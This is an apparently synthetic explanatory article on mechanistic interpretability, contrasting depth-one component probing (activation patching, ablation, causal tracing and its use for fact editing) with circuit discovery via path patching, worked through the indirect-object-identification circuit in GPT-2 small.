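# Component Probing and Circuit Discovery: Causal Graphs of Depth One and Deeper Causal Graphs of Neural Networks

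## Neural networks as causal graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. In much of this work, a researcher changes something inside the network, runs it again and records what happens to the output. Such experiments can support a shallow explanation, which lists the parts that matter, or a deeper one, which also traces how those parts act on one another.

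The language model GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues the sentence "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads, small units inside the model, that copy "Mary" to the output. They also found four heads in earlier layers that steer the copying heads away from "John", which appears twice in the sentence. When the researchers disrupted the signal from these four heads, the copying heads shifted back towards "John".

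Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, described this contrast as one of depth. Component probing, which intervenes on the parts of a network one at a time and measures the effect on the output, looks in his words for "causal graphs of depth = 1". Circuit discovery, which looks for chains of parts, locates "causal graphs of depth > 1". The remark takes up a single sentence, and Mueller does not define depth formally. The natural way to make it exact is to count arrows. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are components of the network and whose arrows, or edges, run from each cause to what it influences. Its depth is the number of edges on the longest route from any component to the output, ignoring the input's own edges. A copying head with an arrow to "Mary" makes a graph of depth one; put a steering head in front of it and the depth is two. (Elsewhere in the field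 "probing" usually means training a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations. Mueller's component probing is a different thing, since it changes the activations.)

Mueller traces this literature's sense of "causal" to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event depends causally on another if it would occur given the other and would not occur without it. In a network, a component causally affects an output if changing the component's activation, the numbers it produces on a given input, would change the output. Researchers can test this directly by setting the activation to another value and observing the output.

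### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and later layers take their input from that sum.

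Attention heads and MLP layers do the processing. A head moves information between positions. It gives each position up to the current one a weight, "attends to" those with high weight, and adds a transformed copy of what it reads there to the stream at the current position. The head computes the weights and the copied content separately, so an earlier component can change where the head attends without changing how it copies, as the steering heads do in the "Mary" example. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

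At the last position, the model multiplies the final state of the residual stream by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers usually treat the rescaling step before the matrix multiplication as fixed. The logits are then a sum with one term per component, because the stream is a sum and matrix multiplication is linear. Every head therefore has a direct edge to the output, as well as edges to the components in later layers that take its output as input.

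Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this out for a toy model with two layers and one head in each. They reduce each head to the matrix that carries its information, W₁ or W₂. With x for the input vector and U for the output matrix, the logits are:

f(x) = xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U

The term xU passes through no head, xW₁U and xW₂U pass through one head each, and xW₁W₂U passes through both. Removing head 1 deletes its direct contribution, xW₁U, and the part that travels through head 2, xW₁W₂U, but the change in the output gives only their sum. Separating them requires a causal graph that includes the edge between the heads.

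A model's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph of how inputs become outputs, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field. Even in GPT-2 small, this graph contains 9,504 pairs of heads in which one sits in an earlier layer than the other, not counting MLP layers, neurons or token positions. A diagram of all this would reproduce the model without making it any easier to understand, so researchers have to decide what counts as a unit (a neuron, a head, a whole layer), which units to keep as nodes, and which edges to keep between them. For the "Mary" task, Wang and colleagues kept 26 heads.

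Some studies select only nodes and return an unordered list of important components. In such cases, Mueller and colleagues assume that each listed component connects to every later one that the order of the layers allows. A graph of depth one is not evidence that its components act independently, because it omits edges between them that nobody measured.

### The "Mary" task and the logit difference

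The example sentence belongs to the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Each sentence introduces two names and then repeats one of them as the giver of an object, and the right continuation is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. As of 2026, researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token and therefore easy to score.

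The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.5 means that "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John". Even so, the right name's average probability was 49%, since words like "the" and "them" are also possible continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, perhaps because a third word can be more probable than both names.

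Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", to other measures. A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure separates which name the model favors from whether it produces a name at all. Components' contributions to the logit difference also add up roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, the difference can rise either because "Mary" gained or because "John" lost. If the model is confidently wrong, a patch that merely damages it will lower the logit of "John" and look like an improvement, so they advise checking the individual logits as well.

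### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard test of whether a component matters. It replaces the component's activation with its value on another input. The numbers below come from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for the TransformerLens software library. The demo runs IOI sentences through GPT-2 small.

1. **Clean run.** Feed in "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and save the activations. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.337.
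2. **Corrupted run.** Feed in the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to" at the end. The right answer is now "John", which leads by 3.202, so "Mary" minus "John" is −3.202. The two prompts have equally many tokens, and each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. **Patched run.** Feed in the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved clean one and let everything after it recompute.
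4. **Comparison.** Measure how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value, then repeat for the next component.

To put components on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the movement by the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The denominator, 3.337 + 3.202 = 6.539, is the total effect, the change in the output when the entire input changes from one prompt to the other. Changing one component while keeping the input fixed gives that component's indirect effect, so the score is the indirect effect as a share of the total effect. A patch that made the two names equally likely would score 3.202 / 6.539, or about 0.49. The scores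 of different components need not add up to 1, because components can interact.

In the demo, patching the entire residual stream at one layer and one position at a time showed where the relevant information sits. In the early layers, nearly all of the effect was at the third name in the sentence (the giver, just before "gave"), which is the only word that differs between the prompts. At layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings, since their four steering heads are in those two layers. The patching result alone could not have shown what those heads act on, though. According to the demo, the technique identifies components without revealing how they connect.

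### Noising and denoising

The four steps above describe denoising, which puts a component's clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a component's corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether its normal activation is necessary to maintain the answer. Both are called activation patching. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the term as copying from clean to corrupted, while *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines it as copying from corrupted to clean.

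Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising and denoising as mirror images. A clean activation copied from a late layer was computed from clean activations in all the layers before it, so denoising one late component can restore the answer while every earlier component stays corrupted. This does not mean the earlier components are unimportant, because the copied activation already reflects their computation on the clean input.

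A patching effect near zero does not establish that a component is not on a causal path between the corrupted input and the output difference, since another component may compensate for the change. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* makes this inference.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's information without necessarily using a matched second prompt. The variants differ in the value that goes in.

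*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the activation having its typical non-zero value. Zero ablation makes more sense for units that are usually zero, such as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many rarely active parts.

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant. The average can still be a value that never occurs. Mueller repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle and whose mean is therefore the centre, which is not on the circle.

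*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, typically one drawn at random, so the replacement is a value the model actually produces. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term to mean noising in general.

Ablation and patching with a matched prompt measure different things. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a single-block model in which ablation removes a component by editing the weights. The effect of a patch depends on the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts, while the effect of the ablation depends on the activation itself. Neither quantity bounds the other. A component with the same activation on both prompts has no patching effect, no matter how much removing it degrades the model's performance.

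Ablation therefore finds more components, including ones researchers were not looking for. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may lower the probability of "is" after "the dog", which makes the neuron look like part of the model's grammar even though it responds to only one noun.

### Choosing the corrupted input

Patching can only transfer information on which the two prompts differ. Everything they share, such as the fact that the sentence is in English or that a name should come next, is the same in both runs, and a swap leaves it alone. Choosing the corrupted prompt therefore amounts to choosing what to remove. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for IOI. With "John and Mary … John" as the clean prompt, they include:

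| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer is now the first name | The value and position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer is a different name, still in second place | The value of the right name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | The detection of a repeated name |
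| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names change and none repeats | All the components relevant to the task |

The top row is the prompt pair from the worked example. Both prompts are valid IOI sentences, so any component that detects *that* a name repeats is active in both runs, and patching can miss it. *How to Think About Activation Patching* recommends thinking of the corrupted prompt as one with three different names, because the model then has no indirect object to identify.

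Wang and colleagues faced the same choice with mean ablation. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content. The paper remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

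The method of corruption also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name in two ways, by replacing it with the other name and by adding random noise to its vector, and then patched every head in GPT-2 small. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, replacement flagged three of the four steering heads and neither of the two heads that detect duplicates, while noise flagged two steering heads and one duplicate-detecting head. Noise also made one duplicate-detecting head appear harmful to the answer, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend replacement. Because the results depend so much on the corruption, methods need to be compared on the same inputs. The benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*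 (2025) therefore fixes the counterfactual input for each test sentence in advance.

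## Testing one component at a time: graphs of depth one

Activation patching tests a single component. Component probing repeats the test for every component in a class, such as every attention head in a model. The researcher first chooses a set of inputs, a rule for selecting replacement activations and a measure of the output. They then replace one component's activations, record how much the measure changes, and undo the replacement before testing the next component. Each component gets one score, usually an average over the inputs.

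The list can be drawn as a star-shaped causal graph, in which every component with a large enough score has an arrow to the output and no arrow connects two components. On the "Mary" task, the copying heads and the steering heads would each have an arrow to the answer, with none between them. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) dates the move beyond such results to 2022. Before then, researchers mostly studied particular features or neurons rather than the whole circuit behind a task.

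### The indirect effect

Mueller and colleagues write the score as a difference between two runs of the model:

IE(m; X, x; Vᵢ, vᵢ, vᵢ′) = m(Vᵢ = vᵢ | X = x) − m(do(Vᵢ = vᵢ′) | X = x)

X is the model's input and x is a specific prompt. Vᵢ is the component under test, vᵢ is its activation when the model runs normally on x, and vᵢ′ is the replacement, which can be an activation from another prompt, an average, or a constant such as zero. The measure m might be the logit difference. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. So the first term is m on an ordinary run, and the second is m on the same prompt with one activation overwritten.

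With this order of subtraction, a positive score means that the intervention lowered the measure. The survey's illustration of the formula and the denoising score in the previous section both use the opposite order, so whether a positive score means that a component helps or hurts depends on the paper's convention.

Mueller and colleagues point out that m in the formula can be any single number, not just one taken from the output. When m comes from a later component, the formula gives a local effect. Component probing always takes m from the output, which keeps its graph at depth one.

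A scan needs one patched run per component for each prompt, so scanning the heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per prompt. Testing every possible set of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers test only some sets. When there are too many components to patch even one at a time, they often estimate the scores from gradients.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) popularized the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, partly because they were dissatisfied with probing classifiers. If a classifier can decode grammatical gender from a model's activations, the information is present, but the model may not use it. The information may be there by coincidence, and it is hard to separate what the classifier learned from what the model had already learned. Mueller and colleagues warn that classifiers can return many false positives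 for this reason.

Component probing tests whether a model uses an activation by changing it and observing what the model then does. Researchers can combine it with classifier-based probing by training a classifier to find a direction in activation space and then measuring that direction's indirect effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), however, lists "causal attribution" and "probing" separately among the ways to locate a behaviour.

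Vig and colleagues took their framework from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate a direct effect from effects that pass through other variables, called mediators. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is the mediator in this example, and in a language model the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

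Their worked example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find out how much of it passes through a given neuron, Vig and colleagues mixed the two prompts:

| Effect | Word in the prompt | Neuron's activation comes from |
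|---|---|---|
| Total effect | man | man |
| Natural direct effect | man | nurse |
| Natural indirect effect | nurse | man |

Each row is compared with the ordinary run, where both entries are "nurse". The last row is activation patching, and its score is the indirect effect expressed as a proportion.

For neurons, they ran this on 2,873 sentences made from 17 templates and 169 professions, and patched at the profession word. For heads, they used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. They swapped "she" for "he" and overwrote each head's attention weights, but didn't change the content that the head copies.

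A few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues then tested how many heads they had to change to reproduce the effect of changing all 144 at once. They used a greedy search, which at each step adds the head that contributes most given those already chosen. It needed 10 heads, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. This goes slightly beyond testing one head at a time, because a head's contribution depends on which heads are already in the set, but the result is still a set without edges. Greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best set, and it was too slow for neurons, so they took the neurons with the highest individual scores in batches of 96. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, the total effect on the profession sentences was 0.12, against 112.3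 in the trained model, so the bias came from training.

For heads, the sum of the individual effects was close to the joint effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues took this as a sign that neurons amplify one another.

Some of that gap probably arises because the effects are proportional changes in a ratio, which compound rather than add. If thousands of neurons each raised the ratio by a tiny percentage, independently of the others, effects summing to 4.0 would compound to about e⁴ − 1, or 54. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference, and the same neurons' effects would add on that scale. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over sentences, but it is a reason to check which scale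 a paper uses before drawing conclusions from scores that don't add up.

### What the arrow stands for

An arrow from a component to the output represents the component's total effect, including its effect through later components, because those components recompute after a patch. For head 1 in the two-layer toy model of the previous section, a single arrow covers both the direct term xW₁U and the term xW₁W₂U, which passes through the second layer. A component with an arrow to the output may therefore have no direct effect on it.

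Part of the trouble is the phrase "direct effect", which has two strict senses. An ordinary patching score is neither of them.

In mediation analysis, the direct effect is how much changing the input from "nurse" to "man" changes the output while one chosen neuron keeps its old value, so it measures all the routes that avoid that neuron. In research on circuits, the direct effect is usually what a component adds to the logits through its own edge to the output, without going through later components. For head 1 in the toy model, this is xW₁U. Yao and Prakash describe how Lieberum and colleagues used direct effects to study how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect on the predicted answer and kept the top 45, which accounted for 80% of the logits of the answer letters. Researchers can read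 a component's direct effect from the sum that makes up the logits, or measure it with path patching, which changes only what a component sends along a chosen route.

Writers also use "direct" loosely. Mueller says that researchers often require each node of a circuit to "directly influence the output when ablated", but an ablation measures the node's end-to-end effect, including any effect that passes through later components. The effect drawn as a direct arrow in the star is called an *indirect* effect, because it is the part of the input's effect that passes through the component.

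A graph's depth also doesn't depend on where the component sits in the network. A neuron in the first layer and a head in the final layer each get a single arrow to the output, though the neuron's arrow covers many more steps of computation. Of the 4% of neurons that reproduced the whole effect in Vig and colleagues' study, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer, so nearly all of the model's computation came after them.

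### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the method to find which internal states carry a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) continues with "Seattle". Their procedure, causal tracing, is denoising with random noise as the corruption. They added noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model tended to get the answer wrong. They then restored one state at a time to its clean value, at one layer and one token, and recorded how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

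Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state just before the answer had a large effect, as expected. An unexpected second site was much earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

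That state is the whole residual stream at one position, so Meng and colleagues then tested MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect. They concluded that the information builds up over several layers, and restored ten neighbouring layers at a time instead. At the last subject token, the best block of MLP layers then recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The unit a researcher chooses to patch can therefore determine whether an effect is found. Scanning single MLP layers would have produced a star with almost no edges, even though those layers matter a good deal as a group.

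They also went beyond a scan by restoring a clean state at the last subject token while holding all the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, so that the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. Restoring the state now had no effect in the lowest layers, but in higher layers it worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention layers in the same way produced no such contrast. The low-layer states had therefore mattered through their effect on the middle MLP layers. The ordinary scan had scored these states without revealing this route, which has two edges, one from the early state to the MLP layers and one from there to the output.

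From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The scores helped suggest this sequence of steps but could not represent it.

### What a score leaves open

A score shows how much a particular intervention changes a particular measure on particular inputs. This is causal evidence that anyone with the model can check, but it leaves out much of what people want to know about a component.

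A component's score is not enough to tell what the component computes, because components that do different things can have the same score. To interpret the three highest-scoring heads in their study, Vig and colleagues had to look at where those heads attend. One attended to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after the mention of that person, and the third to the other person.

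The score also doesn't show where a component gets its information. Two neurons may have equal effects when one gets its information directly from the profession word and the other from a result that earlier layers have computed. Vig and colleagues named path-specific effects, which follow chosen routes from input to output, as a promising next step.

An average can also misdescribe individual inputs. In Meng and colleagues' study, the last token of the subject was decisive on average, but for a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" had no strong effect.

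Mueller suggests that someone who only wants to change a model, by editing or pruning it, may only need to know which components affect the output. The largest body of evidence on this suggestion comes from attempts to edit facts in models.

### Does the score show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a model. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix in one MLP layer as a memory that maps a key, the vector for a subject, to a value, a vector that carries facts about the subject. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that makes the model output "Paris". When they tried the method at every layer and token, edits at the last subject token around layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. They had found the strongest causal tracing effects close to the same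 place, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

That comparison used averages over many facts, so *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) repeated it for individual facts. The study took 652 facts known to GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. For many of the facts, the tracing effect was largest outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should be more successful at layers with larger tracing effects.

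Edits were not more successful where tracing effects were larger. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. When Hase and colleagues tried to predict edit success statistically, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. Knowing which layers work well in general was enough to decide where to edit a given fact.

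These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Scores within a layer therefore varied little, which left little for tracing to explain, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer presumably came from the poor result at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer left 41.5% of the variance unexplained on average, and tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing results were most strongly related to editing success when the task was made to resemble tracing itself, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, it was better to ignore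 the tracing result and edit an early-to-middle layer.

To explain why an edit can work in a layer where tracing finds nothing, Hase and colleagues suggest that, since layers keep adding to the residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. On this view, tracing shows which states carry the information in an ordinary run, but the best place to intervene is a separate question. The evidence is limited to two models of at most 6 billion parameters, short English prompts, and edits to MLP layers.

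Later results are mixed, but none restores the old assumption. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated almost perfectly with editing success in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33), where edits kept working far beyond the layers with the largest tracing effects. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, these correlations are across layers, so even the high one does not show that tracing picks the right layer for an individual fact.

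*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides mild support for tracing. In the model Gemma 3, layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, by less than half a point on three of them and by about four points on the fourth. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline. Given Hase and colleagues' result, the traced layers should be compared with whichever fixed layers work best on average.

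The location identified by tracing can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three different sentences and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are only an illustration, but if the fact were stored in one layer, tracing should find the same layer for each wording.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to choose target layers for each model, while *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that Hase and colleagues' result makes this resource-intensive step "hard to justify on its own terms".

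Conversely, a successful edit is little evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Researchers often test a claim about location by editing there and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model.

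*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) blames the kind of localization instead. It separates the components that look a fact up from those that later extract it for the answer, and argues that output-based scores favour the extraction components because these affect the logits most. Editing those components leaves the lookup intact, which would make the edit less robust. In the paper's measurements, edits guided by causal tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, but so did edits with no localization, which weakens the case against output-based scores in particular. If the argument is right, though, a good edit depends on knowing which components come first and which read from them, and a star does not contain that information.

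## Tracing several steps: circuits as deeper graphs

A circuit shows which components are important and also the order in which they act. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour, such as continuing a sentence with "Mary". Mueller notes that in the literature on causality, "mechanism" means a chain leading from cause to effect.

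An edge stands for the direct influence of one component on another, meaning influence that does not pass through any other node of the graph. A route is a series of edges, each starting where the previous one ended. Routes cannot loop, because components take their input only from earlier parts of the network. Depth is the length of the longest route to the output. It is a property of the graph, not of the model, so the same behaviour can have a different depth if the nodes are whole layers or if MLP layers are left out.

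A deeper graph specifies which components affect one another, so even a correct list of components doesn't determine it. For example, the four steering heads and three copying heads behind the "Mary" answer sit in layers 7 to 10. In 18 of the 21 possible pairs, one head is in an earlier layer and so could influence the other. Each of these 18 edges may be present or absent, so the list is compatible with 2¹⁸, or 262,144, graphs, from a star in which no head affects another to a graph with all 18 edges. Drawing every permitted edge makes the graph look deep but adds no evidence that the heads affect one another.

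Edges into an attention head also need labels, because an influence can enter through the head's queries, keys or values. The head computes all three from the residual stream at each position. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one sets how much weight the earlier position gets, and the value at the earlier position determines what the head copies from there. An earlier component can therefore change where a later head attends by altering its queries or keys, or change what the head copies by altering its values.

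### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching cannot test an edge, because the patched component affects everything after it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to confine the change to one connection, from a sender to a receiver. The sender is a head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of later heads or the final state of the residual stream. The method also uses two sentences, here an ordinary IOI sentence and a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The procedure takes four runs.

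1. Run the three-name sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence and save the same outputs.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the first run. Hold every other head at its output from the second run, and let the MLP layers recompute. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the sender back to normal. Overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it recompute.

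The edge's score is the change in the logit difference between the ordinary run and the fourth run. Wang and colleagues averaged this score over more than 200 sentence pairs.

In the two-layer toy model from the first section, this procedure separates head 1's direct effect on the logits from its effect through head 2. The logits were xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U, and patching head 1 changed the second and fourth terms together. Let x′ be the replacement input, head 1 the sender and head 2 the receiver. The third run gives head 2 the input x + x′W₁ instead of x + xW₁, and the fourth run changes the logits by (x′ − x)W₁W₂U, which is only the part of the effect that goes through head 2. If the receiver is instead the final residual stream, the logits change by (x′ − x)W₁U, which is the direct effect.

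The edge is direct because the other heads are held fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant without this step and acknowledges that its scores include paths through intermediate components and do not establish direct communication between two heads. If head A directly affects only head B, and B affects head C, such a score can still suggest an edge from A to C.

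Path patching as Wang and colleagues used it has a milder version of the same limitation. The MLP layers recompute in the third run, so an edge between two heads may pass through MLP layers. The score also measures an end-to-end effect, the change in the logit difference, rather than the change in the receiver. A sender that changes the receiver a lot without changing the logit difference therefore scores close to zero.

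### Tracing the "Mary" answer back from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards, using each group of heads they found as the receiver for the next round. They write 9.6 for head 6 in layer 9, counting layers and heads from zero.

For comparison, the TransformerLens demo includes a depth-one scan of the same task. Patching one head at a time identified ten heads: 3.0, 5.5, 6.9, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10.

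**Heads that write the answer.** The first round tested the edge from each head, at the last token of the sentence, to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The heads in layers 7 and 8 did not have a large effect here, although they matter a good deal in the demo's scan. They must therefore act mostly through other components, which their scores in the scan could not show.

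Path patching does not identify what a head computes, so Wang and colleagues followed each round with other experiments. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, they took the vector for a name, multiplied it by the matrices a head uses to copy, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. They called these the negative name movers and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

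**Heads that redirect the name movers.** Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on which name they attend to. The second round tested the edge from each earlier head to the name movers' queries at the last token. Four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These are the steering heads from the first section. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

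One-at-a-time patching can hint at this connection. The TransformerLens demo also patched each head's values and attention pattern separately, and found that the middle heads mattered through their values and the late heads through their attention. This is consistent with the middle heads redirecting the late heads' attention, which the demo calls a "natural speculation". But both experiments measured only the effect on the logits. Path patching tests the connection itself by specifying which component receives the patched signal.

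Once they knew the receiver, Wang and colleagues could investigate what the S-inhibition heads send to it. There are two candidates: which name is repeated, and where its first occurrence stands. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences that preserved, randomized or reversed these two pieces of information, and measured the logit difference:

| Information about the repeated name | Position information preserved | Position information reversed |
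|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position is preserved and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for a preserved, random or reversed name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing the position is enough to make the model favour "John", even when the information about the name is correct.

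**Heads that detect the repetition.** The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, but their output depends on the position of the *first* "John", to which they do not attend. Some earlier component must have brought that information to the second "John". The third round of tests therefore covered edges from heads at that token to the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a significant effect.

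Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went" in the example. They behave like the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues had described earlier. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

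To check that this edge carries position, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences with a different name order. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they saw when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The heads also showed the expected attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, so their behaviour is not specific to sentences about Mary and John. The researchers did not explain how an induction head comes to supply a position instead of predicting the next word.

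The demo's scan had found three of these four heads, and its text describes as mysterious that two of them attend to the word *after* the first "John". A list of heads doesn't explain this attention, but tracing the graph one edge further back does.

**Previous-token heads.** An induction head at the second "John" can find "went" only if the residual stream at "went" records that the previous word was "John". The fourth round tested edges from earlier heads to the induction heads' keys at "went". Two heads had sizeable effects, 2.2 and 4.11. On random tokens, these two heads attended to the previous token more strongly than any others in the model, as the explanation requires. They copy "John" forward by one position, and the induction heads then match the second "John" against the copy.

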